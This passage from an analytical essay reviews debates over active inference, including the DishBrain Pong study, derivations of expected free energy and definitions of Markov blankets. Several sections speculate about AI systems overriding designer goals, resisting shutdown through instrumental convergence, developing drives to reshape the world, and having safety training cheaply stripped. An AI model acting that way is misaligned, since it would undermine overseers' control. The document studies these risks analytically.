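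Leventov conceded that he had skipped over the stipulation and that the mechanistic account would be more precise. He still thought active inference offered concepts that apply across designs, whereas "reward" applies to RL agents but not to language models (although developers were already using RL to train chatbots). Byrnes incorporated the exchange into his June 2026 revision. The lizard now runs textbook PPO, and its reward is minus the squared difference between its internal temperature and a set point.

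### Believing, acting and wanting

Active inference unites perception and action, but Byrnes argues that the two need different algorithms. When a prediction about sensory input fails, the input supplies the right answer, so the brain can correct its model in detail. When an action fails, nothing reveals which other action would have been better, so the agent has to learn by trial and error. He also thinks the human brain separates the two physically, with the world model centred on the cortex and the system that evaluates outcomes centred on the striatum.

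The argument is strongest for learning. Once an agent has a good model, it can use the model to predict what a different action would have led to, and planning can then use the same algorithms as inference, as Paul Christiano pointed out in reply to Scott Alexander. But the model may be wrong about actions the agent has never tried.

Leventov accepted that real systems almost always implement the two processes separately, but insisted that one must also study them together. He compared them to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and neither makes sense without the other. Byrnes replied that the brain as he describes it, with many interacting parts, is also a unified system in that sense. By then they disagreed mainly about which level of description deserves attention.

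Byrnes has a practical reason for keeping the processes separate. He credits the brain's use of different rules to update beliefs and desires for the fact that he does not keep opening his wallet expecting to find a wad of cash. He thinks a theory that mixes the two processes makes wishful thinking harder to avoid. In December 2024 he added a shorter version of this objection, that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. He called this "deeply incompatible with the very foundation of Active Inference theory" and said he had not seen anyone deal with it in a way that made sense to him.

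The standard equations allow for the difference between wanting and expecting, because expected free energy keeps predicted and preferred observations separate. After the cold reading in the warm-room example, a controller that leaves the heater off gives a warm reading a probability of 0.43 in its predictions and 0.76 in its preferences, so the objection does not succeed against this form of the theory. But p(o|C) is then called a prediction without being one, which is the problem Schwarz had with the pizza example. The objection is stronger against versions in which a single set of beliefs both predicts and motivates. Defenders of those versions have to appeal to precision, as Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark did with the hunger striker.

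### Neurons that played Pong

Leventov responded to Byrnes's challenge to name a useful claim about the brain's algorithms by citing DishBrain. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), which Friston co-authored, reported that cultured neurons in this system had learned to play the video game Pong.

The team grew cortical cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight of the electrodes stimulated the culture at a place and rate that depended on the ball's position. Software read the activity in two sets of "motor" regions and moved the paddle up or down depending on which set was more active. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they fired at random places and times for four seconds, and after a pause the ball set off again in a random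 direction. The cells received no other reward. If neurons act to keep their input predictable, as the team took active inference to imply, they should come to hit the ball more often.

The main comparison covered 399 sessions, 239 of them with 20 cultures playing the game. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulation driven by random noise. Only the playing cultures had significantly longer rallies in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five, and in those last fifteen minutes they outperformed every control. The human cultures had started out worse than the chips without cells, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. Learning did not reliably carry over from one session to the next.

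The paper's statistics make the effect sound larger than it was. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, an article on the blog Cognitive Wonderland, gives the average rally as 0.7 to 0.9 hits at first and 1.0 to 1.1 after learning. If the paddle returns each ball with the same probability p, the average rally is p/(1 − p) hits, so an increase from 0.8 to 1.05 means the paddle returns 51% of balls instead of 44%.

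The LessWrong user tailcalled noticed that the paddle in the Pong experiment seemed to take up almost half the court, so an average of about one hit might require no learning. Tailcalled thought that if the paper was taken at face value, the experiment had failed and the rest was "statistical spin". Leventov admitted that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract. Byrnes also believes the neurons did not learn Pong, and blames cherry-picking and p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). In *Intelligence with only neurone*, a discussion on the forum of the research company Numenta, one participant similarly complains that the team called a video "representative" without explaining how they chose it.

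P-hacking alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the p-values were below one in ten million. But those p-values may overstate the evidence, since repeated sessions with the same culture are not independent. Kagan and colleagues also did not randomise the experiments, and the investigators knew which condition they were running. A small real effect still seems more likely than no effect.

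Whether it supports active inference is a separate matter. In a second experiment, with 486 sessions, the team replaced the feedback with silence or let the ball bounce on after a miss. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly over time. However, the signals for hits and misses differed in more than predictability:

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 75 mV | 150 mV |
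| Frequency | 100 Hz | 5 Hz |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Pattern | All eight electrodes together | Random places and times |

Byrnes guesses that any real effect came from the waveforms. One of Kagan and colleagues' own measurements also fits their account poorly. They used the entropy of neural firing as a stand-in for average surprise, and after a miss this entropy was higher with silence than with random stimulation, even though random stimulation produced more learning. They reply that entropy inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, and they describe these results as supportive but not conclusive.

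Leventov argued that a uniform culture of neurons can be explained only by simulating every connection or by applying a general theory such as active inference or maximum-entropy RL. The Cognitive Wonderland article gives an explanation between these two. Connections between neurons strengthen when the same patterns of input and output recur. Random stimulation provides no stable pattern to strengthen, so the network drifts towards activity that brings regular input. This is easier to follow than the free energy account, so DishBrain does not meet Byrnes's challenge as he worded it. Active inference still deserves some credit, because it gave the team a reason to try random stimulation as a training signal.

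Most later studies used the same platform. *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* compared the three feedback conditions again, with 12 to 15 cultures in each, and found that better play required feedback. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compared the cultures with deep RL algorithms, and *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* searched recordings from 24 cultures for differences between successful and unsuccessful learning. None of these is an independent replication. A reader of the Cognitive Wonderland article who works in the field pointed to a 2026 experiment by Robbins and colleagues, in which lab-grown brain tissue was given a pole-balancing task. The experiment separated training from performance, so the training signals could not be driving the performance directly. This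 strengthens the case that cultured neurons can learn a task, but it does not establish that they learn by avoiding surprise.

Byrnes says that even a clean result would not persuade him that active inference is the right theory of the cortex. He sees the cortex as an intricate machine for running a learning algorithm, with layers and loops through the thalamus that a dish of neurons lacks. He says that trying to understand that algorithm by studying the dish is like shaking the parts of a dismantled car in a dumpster to see whether it drives. He also points out that people seek out confusion when they watch stage magic. Defenders answer such cases, and the dark room, by broadening "surprise" to include departures from bodily needs. Byrnes argues that they then can no longer cite the Pong experiment, because it tested plain unpredictability.

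A defender could reply that expected free energy takes into account whether there is something to learn, as there is from a magic trick but not from random pulses. To apply this explanation to the dish, researchers would have to specify a generative model for the culture and test its predictions, which Kagan and colleagues left for future work.

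## Roman Leventov's case and the dispute over agent boundaries

Leventov had been recommending active inference to alignment researchers since 2022, before he answered Byrnes. His first post about it connected it to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to need the same means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Active inference does not fix how far ahead an agent plans. Leventov thought the natural horizon was the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI might have no end. Expected free energy diverges over an endless future, but an agent can still reduce it by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. Every active inference agent has a reason to do this, whatever its preferences, so Leventov equated minimising expected free energy with instrumental convergence.

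The formula supports part of this, because its information term rewards learning regardless of the agent's preferences. But instrumental convergence says that agents will want information because it helps them get other things, while the formula credits an agent even for information that serves none of its preferences. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls the information term "intrinsic value". The formula alone also gives an agent no reason to gather resources or resist a shutdown, so those reasons would have to come from particular preferences and a particular model of the world.

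Leventov worried that an AI might come to believe, perhaps from reading the literature, that it is a free energy minimiser, and might put that belief above the goals its designers gave it. His one tentative proposal was to place humans in the AI's Markov blanket, so that it could perceive the world only by talking to people. This assumes that someone can say where an AI's boundary lies.

### An architecture and a theory of agency

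In a later post, Leventov blamed much of the confusion about active inference on the term's two meanings. It can refer to an architecture for an agent that perceives by variational inference, plans by inference and stores its preferences as a distribution over future observations. Engineers can compare this architecture with RL on a given task. It can also refer to a theory of agency, which rests on statistical mechanics and sets a standard for all agents. Anyone who accepts the theory and counts humans as agents must conclude that humans conform to it, but it takes much more to show that the human brain implements the architecture.

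The distinction exposes a circular argument. If researchers score architectures by how well they fit the theory, the active inference architecture always scores best, because it uses the same mathematics as the theory. Leventov pointed out that another design might fit the theory equally well and have other properties engineers want, such as control over where an agent's preferences come from. The theory in its most general form doesn't specify where preferences come from, although this is a central question for alignment. He also thought that an experiment to test the theory might have to run for millions of years of evolution, so evidence is unlikely to settle whether the theory sets the right standard.

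### Goals as beliefs about the future

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov argued that active inference gives simple meanings to words that keep confusing people on LessWrong. In his account, goals are "just beliefs about the future", rewards are constraints on a system's dynamics that shape its beliefs, and goal-directedness is a system's belief that it is an agent with goals.

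This account of goals is too broad, since people expect the sun to set without making it a goal. A 2026 post from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, adds that a goal must be a strong expectation whose fulfilment depends on the agent's own action. By this definition, "I will be well fed" is a goal, while "If I don't eat, I will get hungry" is only a confident belief. But a nervous speaker's firm expectation of stumbling over the words would still count as a goal. To exclude it, the theory has to mark some expectations as preferences, as the separate distribution p(o|C) does.

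Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, sees the blurring of wishes and expectations as a point in the theory's favour. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he told Filan that the theory predicts some wishful thinking by default. Someone hoping to meet a friend may mistake a stranger's face for the friend's, and Kulveit thinks the same mechanism could explain many known cognitive biases. But people make such mistakes much less often than they might, as Byrnes's empty wallet example illustrates. To explain both, a theory has to predict how strong the effect will be.

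In December 2023, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues divided behaviour into three kinds, and Leventov presented their scheme on LessWrong as a refinement of active inference's account of agency.

| Behaviour | How the system selects actions | Suggested examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds without planning, as in model-free RL | Thermostats |
| Sentient | Compares plans by expected free energy | Insects, cultured neurons |
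| Intentional | Also works backwards from a goal state | Mammals |

"Sentient" here means only that a system plans with a model of what its actions will cause. An intentional agent works backward from the state it wants, finding the states one step away, then two, and so on until it reaches its current state. It can then discard any plan that makes no progress, even when the goal is many steps away. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues tested this on grid navigation and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

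Under this scheme a goal is a particular state in the agent's model, which is narrower than a belief about the future. The scheme also separates thermostats from planners, whereas Leventov had told Byrnes that a thermostat is an active inference agent. By this time Leventov was making weaker claims. He wrote that no framework for agency, including this one, was foundational, and that people should judge them all as engineering tools, by how well they support things like oversight and cooperation. He noted that the argument for planning backwards concerned speed, which makes an agent more capable but not safer.

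### Language models

Leventov wanted a vocabulary that would also cover language models, which learn to predict text before anyone gives them a reward. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes such a model as an atypical active inference agent. Training corresponds to perception, because the model adjusts to text as a brain adjusts to sensory input. The model's outputs are its active states. People publish these outputs, pass them to other software or carry out the plans in them, and some of the effects return as new training text.

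In 2023 this return path was slow because developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues list three ways to speed it up: training the next model on text that the last one produced, fine-tuning on conversations with users, and updating the model continuously. They predict that a faster loop would make models more aware of themselves. They compare this to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras, for whom waving is a good way to find themselves on the screens. They also predict that the models would develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them agents.

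Filan objected that the loop already closes each time a model writes a word and then reads it. Kulveit largely agreed but replied that this happens after most of the learning is over, so the model's deeper picture of cause and effect comes from text it did not produce.

The drive to change the world is the more distinctive prediction, but it doesn't follow from training on prediction alone. Such training adjusts a model to fit the text it is given and doesn't reward it for having made that text easier to predict. The drive would appear only if some further process favoured models according to their effect on later data. Greater agency in models trained by RL to act would not confirm the prediction, because the RL training already explains it.

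A language model that has only learned to predict text also lacks the fixed predictions that serve as preferences in active inference. Kulveit says that an active inference system without preferences would just try to make its surroundings more predictable. Like Sennesh, he thinks animals have a few fixed predictions about the body, and he adds that they learn the rest. For example, someone who has learned to expect to wear a jacket outdoors will pick one up on the way out. Later training gives a language model some fixed predictions, such as what a helpful assistant would write, but Filan pointed out that anyone can remove the safety training from a very large model for less than $100. Kulveit answered that animals build their model of the world around their fixed predictions, while developers patch a finished model, so the result is shallower. He also said he prefers active inference to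 an RL description partly for aesthetic reasons, though he finds it hard to describe the first stage of training in RL terms when it involves no reward.

### From the principle to planning

Leventov conceded to Byrnes that the free energy principle is not itself a theory of agency. In the principle's recent form, the path of a system's internal states represents beliefs about the path of external states over the same period. These beliefs are about the present, so active inference needs the two extra assumptions Leventov had named, about the future and about choosing actions. He preferred to call active inference "merely inspired by" the principle, and thought the added assumptions were no more arbitrary than the ones maximum-entropy RL would need to count as a general theory of agency.

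The usual argument for moving from the principle to active inference is that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to choose plans that will minimise it in future, because otherwise it would not be that kind of agent. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) point out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that this argument requires a definition of free energy for future observations, and that there is more than one candidate.

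For an observation already in hand, free energy equals the distance that beliefs move from the prior, minus a term for how well the new beliefs explain the observation. Changing one's mind therefore has a cost. Millidge and colleagues average this quantity over future observations and call the result the free energy of the future (FEF). They find that an agent minimising it would pursue its preferences while exploring as little as possible. Expected free energy is the same quantity minus the information the agent expects to gain:

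G(π) = FEF(π) − E_q(o|π)[D[q(s|o) ‖ q(s|π)]]

How much the free energy of the future penalizes learning depends on how one writes the preferences into the model, but it never rewards learning. In the warm-room example, leaving the heater off has an expected surprise of 0.93 nats relative to the preferred readings, and it would also bring 0.24 nats of information about the room, which lowers its G to 0.69. The principle gives a reason to include the surprise, but Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is there "by construction".

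*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* proposes an alternative to expected free energy (G), in which an agent minimises the divergence between the future it predicts and the one it desires. This objective still rewards gaining information, and it reduces to ordinary free energy once the observation is known. With exact inference it equals G without the ambiguity term, so an agent using it would not favour a warm room just because its sensor is more reliable there. The two objectives can therefore recommend different plans, and the free energy principle doesn't determine which is right.

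Da Costa and colleagues defend expected free energy with a different derivation. They divide the world into external states s, observations o and "autonomous" states a, which the agent controls, and they assume that the path of the environment fully determines the path of the agent. Knowing s then settles o and a as well, so for any future that includes a, and given the agent's history, p(s,o) = p(s|a) p(a). Rearranging gives:

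−ln p(a) = ln p(s|a) − ln p(s,o)

Averaging the right-hand side over the futures that go with action a gives an expected free energy, where p(s|a) represents the agent's predictions and p(s,o) represents its preferences. More probable actions have lower expected free energy.

The derivation is valid, but its "preferences" need not be anything the agent wants. Suppose an awning opens exactly when it rains, which happens on 30% of days, and count opening and closing as its autonomous states. Opening has an expected free energy of −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, and staying closed has −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The formula describes the awning correctly, but the awning counts as preferring dry weather only because most days are dry. Schwarz had complained about this gap between typical and desirable states. Da Costa and colleagues say they do not consider the agent's own representations, so their result cannot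 show that a system plans.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) brings planning closer to ordinary free energy minimisation, again by adding assumptions. It obtains expected free energy from a single variational objective after adding several priors to the generative model. One prior encodes preferences, and others, called epistemic priors, make informative outcomes more probable from the start. Friston and colleagues likewise write that planning emerges "by placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy".

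*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that even those priors are not enough. An agent that infers what is most probable given that it succeeds can end up counting on good luck. If it wants to be rich, it may infer that its lottery ticket will win. This is a mathematical version of Byrnes's worry about wishful thinking. A further correction fixes this by making the agent choose a policy whose results don't depend on lucky events it cannot control. In three grid worlds, agents with both the epistemic terms and this correction outperformed agents that lacked either.

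### Beliefs that do not fit together

Leventov's own biggest objection to active inference was "intrinsic contextuality". A generative model is a single probability distribution, but he thinks most cognitive systems cannot combine all their beliefs into one distribution.

Suppose, for example, that someone answers any two of three yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the two answers always differ. Each pair of answers has a valid probability distribution, but three yes-or-no answers cannot all differ from one another, so no distribution over all three can reproduce the distributions of the pairs. A modeller could repair this example by adding a variable for which pair of questions was asked. The objection is serious only for systems that such a repair would misdescribe, and Leventov believed that these would need a decision theory based on quantum probability.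 He called active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, but in the way that Newtonian mechanics is, since both remain useful.

### A definition of an agent

Jeff Beck, a computational neuroscientist, gave a different defence in the comments on Byrnes's post. He thinks the programme's aim is to define an agent, or any other kind of thing, in terms compatible with physics. Being true by definition is not a flaw in a definition. Beck compared the project to set theory. Mathematicians assumed that every property defines a set until Russell's paradox showed that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves leads to a contradiction. They found the problem only by trying to formalise set theory. Beck suggests that nobody will know whether the ordinary idea of belief is consistent with physics until someone formalises how matter can have beliefs.

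He thinks RL does this badly. It describes an agent by its senses and actions, its method of inference and its reward function, but it doesn't define whether the agent ends at the skull, the fingertips or the things arranged on a desk. It also mixes inference with reward. For example, someone who leaves home without an umbrella may expect dry weather or may not mind getting wet, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone. Beck would define a type of agent by the statistics of its Markov blanket, meaning how often its observations and actions occur together. He admitted that the current version "doesn't quite work for very technical reasons".

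Beck saw a use for this in AI safety. Developers could train a system to reproduce the distribution of human actions and outcomes, then shift the outcomes slightly while keeping the actions typical of humans. Byrnes doubted that anyone could collect the data, because many important human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible. An AI that invents something new must also go beyond what people have already done.

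Byrnes's main answer was that definitions and algorithms are different subjects. If he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could predict everything it would do without settling what it "believes". Beck saw the difficulty of locating an agent's boundary as a reason to look for a better definition, but Byrnes saw it as a sign that the boundary is arbitrary. His answer works for a robot whose algorithm someone understands, but it helps less with a trained neural network, where researchers want to identify goals partly because they don't yet understand the algorithm. Byrnes said he would be interested in a definition, based on the free energy principle, that counted him as an agent but not a rock or a flame. He would then try to restate it without the principle. If that proved impossible or pointlessly convoluted, he would have his first good reason to talk about free energy.

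### Can a blanket follow a grasshopper?

Any such definition requires a way to identify the blanket. In 2023 Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, argued that a blanket cannot follow an agent that moves, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a causal graph has a node for each small region of space and time, and it describes a grasshopper that may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket is a fixed set of nodes, so if it encloses both landing places, it also encloses empty air in the one the grasshopper doesn't use, and if it encloses neither, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the jump. Watching which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. One could give the grasshopper its own node at each moment, but that requires having already identified the grasshopper.

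John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, replied that Demski had defined blankets too narrowly. The inside and outside must be independent given the blanket, but the blanket need not be a cut through a graph. It can consist of variables such as the temperature and light at the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski came to accept this and marked his post as no longer endorsed.

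Wentworth, however, had thought that the simplest version of the proposal still lacked something to specify where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since knowing the temperature of a skin doesn't reveal where the skin is. That is true of the variable's value, but defining the variable requires a rule that picks out the skin in every possible state of the world, and researchers had hoped to get that rule from the blanket. Demski also noted a drawback of the wider definition, which is that an arbitrary random variable need not have inputs and outputs, as a cut through a causal graph can.

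The wider definition also lets too many variables count as blankets. If the blanket variable includes a complete copy of the outside, the inside and outside are trivially independent given that variable, so researchers need a further restriction. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) treats finding a changing blanket as a detection problem in its own right.

Some of the trouble comes from using the name "Markov blanket" for two ideas. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. (They credit the second name to Martin Biehl, a critic of the published definitions.) A Pearl blanket is uncontroversial, but it depends on which variables the scientist chose. Claiming that it marks the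 edge of an organism takes extra premises, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the claim then depends mostly on those premises.

### Rocks

The MATS post also points out that something can have an identifiable blanket without being an agent. A rock, for example, has a clear boundary that usually lasts much longer than an animal's. The post considers requiring an agent to exchange a moderate amount of information with its surroundings, more than a rock does but less than pure noise. Its author was not satisfied with this, because people also belong to families, companies and countries that behave somewhat like agents, which a sharp line between agent and environment leaves out.

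A commenter replied that a rock's boundary is not so robust, because a hammer can destroy a rock, whereas a person hit with a hammer will be injured but still exist. The commenter added that living things keep their blankets by acting on the world to hold their internal states within a certain range. A large enough boulder would also survive the hammer, so the reply depends on the claim about acting. Acting to stay within a range separates people from rocks, but it is feedback control, which a heated room with a thermostat also has, and it can be described without mentioning a blanket or free energy. Requiring the system to compare possible futures with its preferences would exclude the thermostat as well, but that requirement comes from active inference, and checking it means finding out how the system works inside.
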